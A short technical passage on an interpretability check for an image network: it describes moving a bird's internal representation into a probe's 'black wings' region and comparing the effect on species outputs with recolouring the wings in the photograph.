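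The remaining check is to move the representation of a white-winged bird into the region for black wings, and compare the effect on the species outputs with the effect of recolouring the wings black in the photograph. The rule for moving the representation should be fixed in advance rather than trained to produce the desired output. The recoloured photograph passes through the encoder, so any change in the output comes from the network's own processing. If the two interventions change the outputs differently, moving into the classifier's region doesn't reproduce what black wings do in this network, even if the classifier is accurate.
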